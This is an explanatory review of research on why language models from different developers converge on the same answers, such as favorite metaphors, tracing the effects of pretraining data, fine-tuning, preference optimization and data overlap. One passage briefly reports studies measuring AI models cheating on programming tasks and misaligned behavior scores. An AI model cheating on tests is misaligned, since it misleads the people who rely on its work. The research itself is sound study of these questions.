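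Some of the Tulu datasets also appear by name in Olmo 3's data. *Alignment Pretraining* lists four Tulu 3 sets of math and Python exercises, which total about 255,000 examples, or roughly 12% of Olmo 3 Instruct's SFT data. Those four sets and a fifth, on following precise instructions, also account for about 33,000 items in the DPO data, or 13%. The full overlap is probably larger, since newer datasets can reuse older prompts under another name.

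Two training datasets can contain the same prompts but different answers. Ettinger and colleagues, for example, replaced older answers by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with new ones by GPT-4.1. Math exercises are unlikely to teach two models the same metaphor, but chat examples from the same source could, as could shared standards for what makes an answer good.

Comparing this pair is therefore more like testing different pretraining with similar post-training than comparing models from independent companies. If convergence at DPO depends on similar preference data, it could be weaker between models from, say, OpenAI and Anthropic, but one pair of models is too few to tell.

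### How SFT and DPO can both be the main stage

On open-ended tasks, Karouzos and colleagues find that most of a model's loss of diversity happens during SFT. Qiu and colleagues find that two models continue to converge during DPO, by almost a third. These findings are compatible because the first compares one model's answers with each other, while the second compares answers between two models.

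Suppose two base models each choose evenly among the same ten metaphors for time. After SFT, model A splits its answers equally between the river and the thief, and model B between the river and the weaver. DPO then raises the river's share to 80% in both models and leaves 20% for each model's other metaphor.

| | One model's answers match each other | The two models' answers match |
|---|---|---|
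| Base models | 10% | 10% |
| After SFT | 50% | 25% |
| After DPO | 68% | 64% |

Repetition rises mostly during SFT, while agreement between the models rises mostly during DPO. The stage that seems decisive therefore depends on whether a researcher tests only model A or compares A with B.

In this example, DPO makes the models' preferences more alike and each model more repetitive. It is less certain how much the real models' preferences converged, because the distance between two models also shrinks when each one repeats itself more. In Fortier and colleagues' data, the average within-model distance for Olmo 3 7B and Tulu 3.1 8B fell 25%, from 0.252 after SFT to 0.188 after DPO. Qiu and colleagues measured a 32% fall in the distance between the models, which is not much larger. The two groups used different embedding models, so one figure can't be subtracted from the other, but repetition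 within each model may account for much of the convergence at DPO.

Limited evidence also suggests that the models' favorite answers had already become more similar by the end of SFT. Fortier and colleagues print one metaphor for time from each of their 12 checkpoints, and all 12 compare time to a river. With an assistant-style prompt, the Olmo 3 7B base model compared time to a thief in 85% of its responses, while the Llama 3.1 base model preferred the river. If Olmo 3 7B had still preferred the thief that strongly after each of SFT, DPO and RLVR, the chance of getting a river from all three checkpoints would have been below 1%.

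Olmo's favorite metaphor therefore seems to have changed by the end of SFT to the one Llama already had, as we would expect if the similarity came from post-training. But the finished models were asked directly for a metaphor, whereas the base models had to complete a sentence that began "time is". A base model's favorite can depend on the wording of the prompt, so the base version of Olmo might also have preferred the river with a different prompt.

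## Experiments that change the fine-tuning data or the prompt

Released checkpoints show when a model's answers changed, but each training stage uses so many examples that it is hard to tell which ones caused the change. Fortier and colleagues therefore ran their own supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which they controlled everything the model learned about metaphors after pretraining.

### Teaching a format and nothing else

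The experiment started with the 8B Llama 3.1 base model and 950 examples from LIMA, a small set of instructions and answers that includes no requests for metaphors. It added 30 such requests, with answers in the form "[topic] is a [vehicle]". A metaphor's vehicle is the thing it compares its subject to, such as the river in "time is a river". None of the 30 examples used the five test topics (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope) or the vehicles under study.

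When the researchers sampled 100 metaphors per topic, this model had a clear favorite for most topics. If SFT created favorite answers by supplying them, the model should have had none. The favorites included a river for time, a photograph for nostalgia, a shadow for doubt and a map for language. Answers about hope varied more, and the most common was a compass. Training with a less common format, "Like [vehicle], [topic] is", produced similar vehicles but weaker favorites.

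The researchers then added one metaphor for each topic, as the answer to the exact request used in the test. When the added metaphor used the vehicle that was already most common, that vehicle's share rose to between 48% and 92%, depending on the topic. When it used the sixth most common vehicle, that vehicle's share reached only 1% to 12%. Added food vehicles, such as a sandwich for time, never appeared, even though the model was tested after 14 passes through the data and had therefore seen the sandwich 14 times as the answer to the same request.

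These runs used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. This might preserve the base model's tendencies, so Fortier and colleagues repeated the main tests with full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights. The table gives the share of answers that used the most common vehicle for each topic.

| Topic and favorite vehicle | Format only | One example of the favorite added | One food example added |
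|---|---|---|---|
| Time: river | 57% | 90% | 39% |
| Nostalgia: photograph | 79% | 75% | 32% |
| Doubt: shadow | 20% | 39% | 16% |
| Language: map | 31% | 59% | 18% |
| Hope: seed | 30% | 60% | 26% |

Again, no food vehicle appeared in any answer.

### Whether fine-tuning can create a favorite

Fortier and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can amplify convergence but not introduce it. Their follow-up shows that this depends on how often an example appears in the fine-tuning data, since five to seven copies of the sandwich metaphor were enough for the model to adopt it.

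Simple arithmetic can account for both results. With full fine-tuning, one river example raised the river's share from 57% to 90%, which multiplies its odds by about seven. Suppose every copy of any vehicle multiplies its odds by seven, and the sandwich starts at 1 in 10,000. One copy raises it to about 1 in 1,400, so it would probably not appear in 100 answers. Five copies multiply its odds by nearly 17,000, so it would make up more than 60% of answers. The real effect is less regular, since the factor was smaller for the other topics and the photograph's share didn't rise at all. Still, the sandwich's low starting probability could explain its failure without any barrier to new ideas.

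The food examples also lowered the favorite's share, an effect that the conclusion leaves out. With full fine-tuning, the share fell on all five topics, from an average of 43% to 26%. With LoRA, the average fell less, from 39% to 32%. The model didn't copy the odd metaphors, but it seems to have become somewhat less likely to use the usual ones. These runs are worth repeating with different random seeds, because changing the seed can noticeably alter a fine-tuned model.

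The 30 original examples probably also taught a style, not just a format, because Claude wrote them with instructions to be creative. Fortier and colleagues found that the style of examples affects a model's answers. They showed base models three sample metaphors, then asked for one about time. When the samples used well-known comparisons (a rollercoaster, a drug and a storm), 82% of the answers compared time to a river and 17% to a thief. When the samples used less conventional ones (a library, a garden and a kettle), 27% used a river and 2% a thief, and the rest compared time to 26 other things. None of the samples used a river, so examples can change how often a model's favorite metaphor appears without mentioning it.

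The experiments are also limited in scale. They cover five topics and one base model fine-tuned on just under a thousand examples, whereas Olmo 3 Instruct learned from more than two million. Fortier and colleagues did not test what happens when the whole character of the SFT data changes, or examine the pretraining text in detail. They infer that the favorites come from pretraining because the SFT data didn't contain them. However, a preliminary check found that a vehicle's frequency in a pretraining corpus doesn't by itself predict whether it becomes a favorite. If favorites come from pretraining, we would expect a close connection, at least if the count covered the right contexts, so it remains unexplained how web text leads to a favorite metaphor.

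The experiments show that a base model can become repetitive after very little post-training, even when no one supplies the answer it repeats. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that post-training produces shared answers only through shared datasets. Preference optimization can't explain the repetition, because this model had none, apart from the use of a reward model to choose which checkpoint to test.

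### Three base models and an assistant's greeting

Fortier and colleagues also tested base models, which have had no fine-tuning. In the plainest prompt, the model had to continue the text "Here is a metaphor about time: time is". Llama's answers ranged from a rubber band to a worm. The answers became much more alike when the researchers put "Sure! Happy to help." before the same text, as an assistant might. The table shows each base model's most common answer with this opening.

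| | Llama 3.1 8B | Olmo 3 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | river, 87% | thief, 85% | thief, 76% |
| Nostalgia | time machine, 30% | blanket, 31% | ghost, 16% |
| Doubt | shadow, 51% | shadow, 30% | shadow, 37% |
| Language | bridge, 21% | bridge, 56% | bridge, 43% |
| Hope | light, 33% | candle, 29% | lighthouse, 34% |

Before any post-training, models from three developers had the same favorite metaphor for doubt and for language. For hope, each chose a different source of light. When the topic was time, if we paired an answer from Olmo with one from Qwen, both would use a thief about 65% of the time (0.85 × 0.76). Two answers from the newer commercial models that Schaeffer and colleagues tested would both contain a river about as often. So for at least this pair and this topic, base models agree about as much as finished products do, as we would expect if the similarity came from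 pretraining.

But the other two base models agree on the thief as a metaphor for time, whereas released models mostly choose the river. Llama's base model already preferred the river and, given the shares in the table, would match Olmo's at most 24% of the time. If the other two base models really preferred the thief, something after pretraining must have moved different developers' models from different starting points to the same answer. Fortier and colleagues' injection runs suggest that this shift isn't trivial. The thief was the sixth most common metaphor for time in their fine-tuned Llama, and it remained far behind the river after they added a single example.

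As with the Olmo checkpoints, no firm conclusion is possible because the base models received a different prompt. "Time is a thief" is a familiar saying, and the unfinished sentence may have elicited it. Llama's favorites also varied. With the greeting, its base model preferred a time machine for nostalgia, a bridge for language and a light for hope. After the format-only fine-tuning, it preferred a photograph, a map and a compass, although the new data contained none of these. Fortier and colleagues suggest that a base model may hold several strong associations for one topic, and that prompts and SFT data affect which one it produces. Giving the aligned versions of Olmo and Qwen the same unfinished sentence would help to show whether post-training or the different prompt changed their favorite.

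The greeting is not neutral either, because it works by drawing on text the base model has already seen in which an assistant talks like this. Some of that text may come from other chatbots.

### Whether alignment is superficial

Fortier and colleagues' design relies on the superficial alignment hypothesis, which the LIMA study proposed in 2023 after fine-tuning on about 1,000 examples had turned a base model into a capable assistant. The hypothesis is that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learned almost entirely during pre-training", and that alignment teaches it which formats to use with people. Lin and colleagues later got untuned base models to follow instructions using only a carefully written prompt.

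Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, make the hypothesis measurable by asking how long a program must be to reach a given score on a task when it can use the pretrained model. The program's length includes any prompt, training examples or added weights. For some tasks, 151 kilobytes was enough for strong performance.

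Other studies also suggest that much of what alignment adds is style. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) found that the easily transferred part of alignment mostly affects words that organize an answer, such as an opening "To find". Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025), in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, instruction-tuned 90 models and found that their task scores correlated with the base models' scores when given worked examples.

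Critics reply that post-training can do much more. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) reports that style stops improving after about 100 examples, while performance on tasks such as mathematics keeps rising as examples are added. It also reports that models can learn new facts after pretraining. Vergara-Browne and colleagues' own results show one large effect of post-training. Getting the best performance from a pretrained model sometimes required a program of several gigabytes, and post-training shortened the program by orders of magnitude.

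This dispute is about what a model can do. Any base model can already write that time is a river or a thief, but which one it will write remains an open question. Picking one of 16 equally likely metaphors takes only four bits of information, so 151 kilobytes could specify a favorite for about 300,000 prompts. Alignment could therefore be superficial in Vergara-Browne and colleagues' sense and still determine every answer that different developers' models share.

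### Swapping the fine-tuning data

Released models from two companies differ in both pretraining and post-training. Fine-tuning one base model in several ways, as Fortier and colleagues did, separates the two but can't show whether another base model would have reacted differently. A swap experiment addresses both problems by training all four combinations of two base models and two instruction datasets. A behavior that comes from pretraining should stay with the base model when the instruction data changes, while one that comes from the instruction data should appear in whichever base model is trained on that data.

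Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, ran such a swap to find the source of cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from rational judgment. They fine-tuned two base models, OLMo-7B (a predecessor of Olmo 3) and Google's T5-11B, separately on Tulu-2, which consists of conversations with an assistant, and on Flan, a collection of more than 1,000 language tasks. They trained each of the four combinations three times, producing 12 models. Each run used a different random seed, which changes the order of the examples and the initial values of the added weights, so they could measure how much chance alone could alter the results.

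They tested for 32 biases by asking a model two versions of a question and comparing its answers. One bias is the framing effect, in which people prefer a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% mortality rate. Scores run from −1 to 1, and 0 means no bias. These are the average framing scores.

| | Trained on Tulu-2 | Trained on Flan |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| T5-11B | 0.13 | 0.11 |

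Here the base model accounts for nearly all of the difference, but the pattern was less clear for other biases. T5's average score for information bias, a preference for information that can't affect the decision, was 0.45 when fine-tuned on Flan and 0.04 when fine-tuned on Tulu-2. The Tulu-2 scores varied widely across the three seeds (−0.38, 0.38 and 0.13).

To judge all 32 biases together, Itzhak and colleagues treated each model's scores as a point and compared two ways of grouping the 12 points. The silhouette score measures how much closer points are to their own group than to the other one, with a maximum of 1. Grouping by base model scored 0.104, grouping by instruction data scored 0.028, and random groups averaged 0.014. They concluded that pretraining is the main source of the biases and that instruction data makes smaller adjustments.

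The ranking is clear, but 0.104 is a low score. On average, two models with the same base were only 11% closer together than two with different bases. For models with the same instruction data, the figure was 4%. Itzhak and colleagues repeated the analysis with six models that other groups had fully fine-tuned from Llama 2 and Mistral, and found the same ranking (0.096 against 0.014). But six models can be divided into two sets of three in only ten ways, so even a perfect division would come up by chance one time in ten.

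OLMo and T5 differ in architecture and size as well as in their training text, so the swap can't show which of these produced the biases attributed to pretraining. The main runs used LoRA and a small part of Flan, and more instruction data might have changed the biases more.

A swap explains differences between models, so its result is hard to apply to convergence. Itzhak and colleagues found that fine-tuned models differ depending on their base model, which is evidence that pretraining matters but not that it makes rival models alike. Suppose all four models in a swap answered with a river. Both base models might have favored it, or both datasets might have taught it, and the swap alone couldn't distinguish these explanations. A more informative test would give the same ordinary instruction data to base models with different favorites, such as Llama, which favors the river, and Olmo, which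 favors the thief. If both then chose the river, the data would be the likely cause.

Sun and colleagues ran a similar experiment on style, and their result supports the opposite conclusion. Their classifier could barely distinguish two base models fine-tuned on the same ChatGPT conversations. One likely reason is that every conversation contains vocabulary and formatting to imitate, while few instruction examples show how to respond to a framed choice. A base model's habits should persist most where the fine-tuning data contains few relevant examples.

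### Opinions and values

Political opinions are a good test of that idea, because chat data does contain them. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) used another crossed design in *Value Drifts*. They fine-tuned two Llama 3 and two Qwen3 base models on WildChat and on Alpaca, a synthetic set of everyday instructions. They then asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether to stop immigration, and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

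The models' answers shifted toward the stance most common in their fine-tuning data. Of the relevant examples in WildChat, 72.3% were neutral, and models trained on it became more neutral. Alpaca's examples were mostly supportive, and so were the models trained on it. On immigration, WildChat raised the smaller Llama model's probability of a neutral answer by 0.38, mostly within the first tenth of training. Alpaca raised that probability by 0.01 and the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. Base models from Meta and Alibaba shifted in much the same direction when fine-tuned on the same examples.

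Preference optimization on two popular datasets usually changed these stances less. Bhatia and colleagues describe the changes as minimal, although one method raised support on climate change by 0.27, which is not small compared with the effects of SFT. They attribute the generally weak effect to the data, because the preferred and rejected answers in most pairs took similar stances and differed mainly in style. When they built pairs with opposite stances, direct preference optimization (DPO) raised support on immigration by 0.53. The same should hold for metaphors. If both answers in a pair compare time to a river, the pair doesn't train the model to choose that metaphor over comparing time to a thief.

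Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, controlled the opinions in the fine-tuning data more tightly. They fine-tuned base models from Meta, Alibaba and the Allen Institute on survey questions that most Democrats and most Republicans answer differently, and varied the share of each party's answers in 11 steps. Llama's agreement with the Democratic answers ranged from 0.00 to 0.99, depending on the mixture. When the models answered directly, they generally exaggerated the imbalance, so a model trained on 70% one party's answers gave that party's answers more than 70% of the time. Reasoning before answering reduced the exaggeration. The models also shifted on questions the data didn't cover, but by less.

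These results are compatible with Llama's failure on the sandwich. A survey question has two to five options, and a base model probably gives each a reasonable chance. Liu and colleagues also rewrote every training question in 25 ways, so their models trained on far more examples of each opinion than Llama did of the sandwich. Ordinary SFT data is likely to fall between these two cases. It may include many examples of how to discuss a contested subject but hardly any metaphors for time.

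Neither of these studies shows how the models would have responded without post-training, and Bhatia and colleagues explicitly leave pretraining aside. For *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled the pretraining data of three models from different organizations, Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, along with Olmo 3's SFT and DPO data. They used language models to label the documents' politics and their stances on eight issues, including migration, welfare and environmental protection.

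The pretraining datasets contained 1.7 to 2.6 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one, compared with 6.3 in the SFT data and 4.5 in the DPO data. Ceron and colleagues had chosen models whose source datasets didn't overlap, yet the stances in the pretraining datasets had an average correlation of 0.96 across the eight issues. Developers may therefore give their models similar opinions without using the same datasets, because the web pages they collect express similar opinions.

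The models' stances correlated with those in their training data at 0.88 on average. Olmo's base model already leaned the same way as its later versions, though less strongly. This fits the claim that both pretraining and post-training contribute, but the correlation doesn't show which data caused the stances. The stances in the datasets are so similar that a model trained on one would have stances that correlate with nearly all of them, and the correlation covers only eight issues. Base models also often fail to answer such questions properly, which could make their opinions look weaker than they are.

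There is a little evidence from commercial models. For Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, researchers applied Gemini's usual SFT to versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been pretrained. The resulting models closely matched the production models on tests of safety-related behavior, such as refusing harmful requests or cheating on a programming task. Training after SFT seems to have added little to these behaviors in Gemini, though the researchers do not extend the finding to other model families. Because they used only Gemini's own SFT data, they could not separate its effect from that of pretraining. The same team's follow-up, *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?*, reports that removing examples of an unwanted behavior from the SFT data is often surprisingly ineffective at preventing that behavior. The behavior may have come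 from pretraining, or the remaining examples may still have taught it indirectly.

A more direct test would change the pretraining text and keep the post-training the same. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) describes roughly this kind of experiment, in which Tice and colleagues added text about well-behaved AI systems to a model's pretraining data. The model's score on a test of misaligned behavior fell from 45% to 9%, but post-training weakened the effect.

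## How much pretraining data developers share, and what sharing does

The pretraining explanation assumes that different developers train on much the same text. Researchers can compare the datasets directly for open models, but for the leading commercial models they have to rely on what the developers say.

### What developers disclose

Developers used to describe their sources in research papers. Based on such papers, *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) lists OpenAI's GPT, Google's PaLM, Meta's Llama, Microsoft's Phi and AI21's Jamba as trained on parts of Common Crawl. GPT, PaLM and Llama were also trained on Wikipedia and books.

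For newer models, the main source of information about pretraining data is the summary that the EU's AI Act requires. Maynard's *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* compares summaries for 11 models from seven providers. All seven said they used publicly available datasets, a category broad enough to cover almost anything. The form has only three size bands for text, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open 3-billion-parameter model SmolLM3 are all in the top band, above 10 trillion tokens. Developers report whether they used a kind of source, but not how much of it.

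According to the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), most providers name Common Crawl but not the version, although versions cover different collection periods. No provider lists the websites it crawled itself, even though the form asks for them. The lab found only one summary from a Chinese developer, MiniMax, and none from DeepSeek, whose V3 model gave answers especially similar to GPT-4o's in the survey by Jiang and colleagues. California also has a disclosure law, but PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) describes the first filings from OpenAI and Anthropic as similarly general.

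Without these details, nobody can include data overlap in a statistical analysis of commercial models. Kim and colleagues used features such as developer, architecture, size and accuracy to explain 34% to 62% of the variation in how often models agreed on wrong answers. Shared data may account for some of the rest.

### How much open datasets overlap

Some open datasets overlap because one includes another. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) reports that half of the unique documents in RedPajama come from C4, an older selection of pages from Common Crawl. Some datasets also share sources other than Common Crawl. RedPajama and Dolma add curated text such as Wikipedia, as *DataComp-LM* (2024) explains, whereas RefinedWeb uses only Common Crawl. RedPajama, The Pile and The Stack all include code from GitHub.

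Few documents appear in many datasets. *What's In My Big Data?* found that the amount of shared text fell quickly to zero as the number of datasets compared increased. Its method counts only exact copies, so it misses pages that two developers cleaned differently.

*Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) also looks for near-copies, in languages other than English. The table gives the amount of matched text, in billions of tokens, for four datasets that all come from Common Crawl.

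| Datasets | Arabic | Turkish | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 and CulturaX | 9.16 | 5.23 | 1.49 |
| FineWeb-2 and HPLT 2.0 | 5.62 | 9.19 | 2.08 |
| CulturaX and FineWeb-2 | 6.11 | 5.18 | 0.54 |
| C4 and FineWeb-2 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.46 |

C4 shares 3 to 14 times as much text with CulturaX as with FineWeb-2. This comparison uses amounts of text rather than percentages, so it partly reflects the size of each dataset, and the pattern in English may differ. Still, it shows that knowing two developers both trained on Common Crawl is a poor basis for estimating how many pages they have in common.

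Overlap can be lower still when a developer crawls the web itself. *RefinedGAW* (2026) describes a collection of German academic web pages and PDFs in which about nine in ten documents had no likely match in any of three general German datasets.

### Documents, sources and habits of expression

Two developers may train on the same documents, on different documents from the same sources, or on unrelated documents written in a similar style. *Dolma* (2024) reports that Google Patents supplies more of the Dolma dataset's web text than any other site, followed by the websites of the scientific publishers Nature and Frontiers. Another dataset could take just as much text from those sites without including any of the same pages, and it would still teach a model the style of patents and scientific papers.

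Sharing documents should matter least for common expressions. Suppose the web contains 20,000 metaphors for time, each on its own page, and 40% of them compare time to a river. If two developers split these pages at random, with no page going to both, the river's share will usually differ by less than one percentage point between the two halves. Both models will learn that the river is popular. But if a striking phrase appears on only three pages, there is a one in four chance that all three go to the same developer and the other developer's model is never trained on the phrase.

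Identical wording in two models' answers is therefore better evidence of shared documents than a shared idea is, although the wording could also come from post-training. Real developers don't divide the web at random. If one keeps mostly reference pages and another keeps mostly fiction, their models could use quite different metaphors. Even so, the three non-overlapping datasets that Ceron and colleagues studied contained very similar political stances.

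### The component-sharing hypothesis

Experiments can vary how much data two models share. Much of this research grew out of concern about automated decisions. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that competing employers who rank job candidates with the same algorithm can make worse hires overall than if each had used its own less accurate method.

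Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, extended the idea to systems that are not identical but share parts, such as training data or an underlying model. Their component-sharing hypothesis is that such systems will more often fail the same people. To test it, they divided the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed independently:

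H = P(all systems fail the same person) / product of the systems' failure rates.

If two systems each misjudge 10% of people and their mistakes are independent, both would misjudge the same person 1% of the time. If both actually misjudge 3% of people, H is 3.

The main experiments used records about people, such as 1,000 German credit contracts and US census data. Bommasani and colleagues trained a separate model for each of two or three predictions, such as whether someone had a job or health insurance. The models were all trained on the same people's records in the "fixed" condition, and each on a different random sample of the same population in the "disjoint" condition. The researchers tried four types of model, including logistic regression and small neural networks, and averaged 25 runs for each setting.

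Sharing records generally made the models fail the same people more often, while each model's error rate stayed nearly the same. There were exceptions, partly because so few people are failed by every model that H is unstable. The effect of sharing also shrank as the samples grew. Once each sample is large enough to represent the whole population, it matters little whether the models learned from the same people. Pretraining datasets are enormous, so the same reasoning suggests that overlap between documents adds little to the models' agreement on common expressions, as long as developers choose pages in similar ways.

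The results for shared models were mixed. Bommasani and colleagues trained image classifiers on photographs of celebrities, either from scratch or starting from CLIP, a large model trained on images and text from the web. The classifiers trained from scratch had the most shared failures, although the hypothesis predicts more among those built on CLIP. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that CLIP's much broader data kept these classifiers from learning quirks of the celebrity photographs.

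The text experiments compared three ways of adapting RoBERTa, a shared language model. Leaving it unchanged and training only a final classifier produced the most similar failures. Updating 0.08% of its weights reduced the similarity about as much as updating all of them. The proportion of a model that two systems share is therefore a poor measure of how similarly they will behave.

### Splitting datasets

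Li and colleagues varied overlap more gradually. They trained pairs of models on datasets of equal size and set the proportion of shared examples from 0 to 1. The models included image classifiers and small text generators. The text generators were trained on either Shakespeare or TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. The researchers split each text collection into 80 blocks and assigned the blocks to one or both models.

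They then gave both models the same inputs and compared the internal representations, the lists of numbers that a network computes on the way to its output. Their main measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), is higher when inputs that are close together in one model's representations are also close together in the other's, up to a maximum of 1. CKA rose steadily with overlap in nearly all the experiments, including on kinds of data that neither model had been trained on.

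Overlap in tasks had a similar effect. Li and colleagues trained pairs of classifiers on identical images of colored shapes and digits but gave them different labels. One might learn to name the shape, for example, and the other the digit. The more the labels had in common, the more similar the representations became. The training task can thus affect how similar models are even when their data is the same.

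Li and colleagues compared the two causes by calculating the mutual information between overlap and CKA, which measures how much knowing one reveals about the other. It was 0.360 for shared data, 0.566 for shared tasks and 0.747 when both varied together. These figures don't show that tasks matter more, because mutual information measures how predictable a relationship is rather than how large the effect is. The task figure also comes from one type of model and one artificial dataset, whereas the data figure averages over several.

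These results are hard to apply to chat models' answers because the language models were tiny and both models in each pair had the same architecture. Similar representations also don't guarantee similar answers. Two models could represent the word "time" in nearly the same way, but one could give the river a probability of 0.40 and the thief 0.38, while the other gives the reverse. After strong sharpening, the first would usually answer with the river and the second with the thief. The experiments support the claim that sharing data makes models more alike, but they don't show how much of the agreement on a metaphor comes from shared data.

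### Attention in 67 models

In *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026) compared 67 released models of realistic size. When a language model processes a text, a mechanism called attention controls how much it draws on each earlier token. For each of 850 documents, the researchers added up the attention that each token received, which gave a profile of the tokens each model drew on most. They then used rank correlation to measure how closely two models' profiles of the same document agreed, with 1 meaning that both models put the tokens in the same order of importance.

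| Pair of models | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Base model and its instruction-tuned version | 0.968 |
| Same family and data, different sizes | 0.889 |
| Same data and size, different random seeds | 0.821 |
| Same architecture, different developers | 0.788 |
| Different developers, data and tokenizers | 0.755 |
| Two models given different documents | 0.014 |

Post-training changed these profiles less than rerunning pretraining with a new seed did. The seed figure includes some very small models, but it was only 0.900 even for the largest size tested, 410 million parameters.

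The correlation of 0.755 between developers is weak evidence that pretraining makes their models write alike, for example by choosing the same metaphor. The profiles describe how a model processes an existing text, and post-training can greatly change what a model writes without changing its profile much. The average base model and its instruction-tuned version have almost the same profile, yet Karouzos and colleagues found that post-training removed about two thirds of the variety in Olmo 3's answers. The correlation may mostly reflect the documents themselves, since any competent model has to rely on their informative words.

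Maiorca and colleagues prove that, under a smoothness assumption, two models that predict nearly the same next tokens must also respond similarly to changes in the input. They don't prove that models with similar attention make similar predictions.

### The same text with different random seeds

If two models learn from exactly the same text, any difference between them must come from something other than the data. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) allows this comparison by releasing ten versions of a small language model at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. All were trained on the same dataset, and the versions at each size differ only in their random seed.

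*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured the KL divergence between these models' next-token predictions throughout training. The models first became more alike as they learned how common each word is, then grew apart as they began to use context, even though every model was getting better at prediction. After about 2,000 steps they slowly became more alike again, and the larger models did so faster. The smallest models ended training about as far apart as they had started.

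The models agreed most on frequent tokens and on function words such as "the" and "of". They agreed less on nouns, verbs and adjectives, and their predictions for rare tokens were further apart at the end of training than at the beginning. The vehicle of a metaphor is usually a noun, so even complete overlap in pretraining text may not be enough to make two small models favor the same one. Larger models probably come closer to the theoretical result that models trained on the same text learn the same distribution, but Fehlauer and colleagues tested no model larger than 410 million parameters, about a twentieth the size of the smaller Llama and Olmo models discussed earlier.

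Models can differ more when they share only part of their pretraining data. *Double Trouble* (2026) compared pairs of models trained on the same English documents, where one model in each pair was also trained on a second language. Their internal representations of English differed more than those of English-only models with different random seeds, for all eight second languages tested. Two developers who share much of their English web text could therefore get different models because of the other data they use.

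### Models trained on unusual text

A few models have been trained on text that mainstream developers hardly use. The largest historical language model described so far is talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) argues that modern models are "closely related to one another" because all of them learned from the web, directly or through other models' outputs. Training on different sources could show which of their behaviors come from the web and which come from human language in general.

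Levine and colleagues also built a "modern twin" of talkie with the same architecture and amount of computation, but trained it on recent web pages from FineWeb. The two models performed similarly on core language and number tasks, but talkie did worse on tests of knowledge. Removing questions that would make no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. These benchmark scores don't show whether the two models write similar things when many answers are acceptable.

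The evidence on other unusual models has the same gap. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) presents models trained only on public domain and openly licensed text, and compares them with ordinary models on knowledge, reasoning and coding. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) had 240 people interact with either talkie or GPT-5.5, and measured changes in the people's views of the past rather than similarities between the models.

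The closest comparison is *Chronologic* (2026), which tests whether models assign a higher probability to authentic historical text than to alternatives. Modern models sometimes did worse than chance because they assigned higher probabilities to modern-sounding answers. The base version of talkie did best in every category. This is good evidence that pretraining text affects which answers a model rates as more likely, at least in matters of style. But fine-tuning a modern Qwen model on historical text also improved its results considerably, so later training can change these probabilities too.

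An anecdote about talkie supports the same conclusion. Levine and colleagues began its post-training with examples from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and similar books, then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge its answers during preference optimization. After this process, an earlier version with 7 billion parameters was "speaking in listicles", the numbered or bulleted articles common on the web. The model had apparently learned this habit from the judge's feedback, since its pretraining data contained almost no modern text. If so, developers who use similar judges could give their models similar habits even when their pretraining data differ, although this example concerns format rather than ideas.

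In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) took stricter steps to avoid this problem. They trained TypewriterLM on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913, nearly all from books. For fine-tuning, they took the answers from old documents and rejected any answer that used content words not found in its source passage. Claude wrote instructions to fit the first 1,000 answers, but the answers contain little that a modern model could have added.

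Nobody appears to have published the decisive comparison, which would ask such models and ordinary ones the same open-ended questions and measure how often their answers match. Talkie and its twin would suit this test well. Researchers could give both the same post-training, then ask each for metaphors about time and the other topics that Fortier and colleagues used. They could also check beforehand which answers each base model ranks highest.

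If both models answered "river", and talkie's base model already ranked it first, the preference would predate the web, as a habit of English writers that is at least a century old. If the two base models had different favorites but agreed after post-training, the shared post-training would be the likely cause. If the different favorites persisted after the same post-training, that would show that the choice of pretraining text matters, but not exactly why, because the twins' data differs in genre as well as date, and talkie's contains many scanning errors.

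## Quality classifiers that select similar web pages

Developers who keep different web pages can still end up with similar writing in their pretraining data if they choose the pages by the same standard. Many now use a quality classifier, a small model that scores web pages, and keep only the high-scoring ones. Several of these classifiers were trained on the output of chat models, either scores that a chat model gave to sample pages or conversations that it wrote. Chat models may therefore be making developers' pretraining data more alike.

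Developers used similar standards to select web pages before there were chat models to learn from. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2025) notes that OpenAI, Meta and Google all used classifiers to filter data for GPT-3, the first Llama and PaLM. Meta's classifier used Wikipedia as its example of good text, and Google's used Wikipedia and books.

### How a page gets its score

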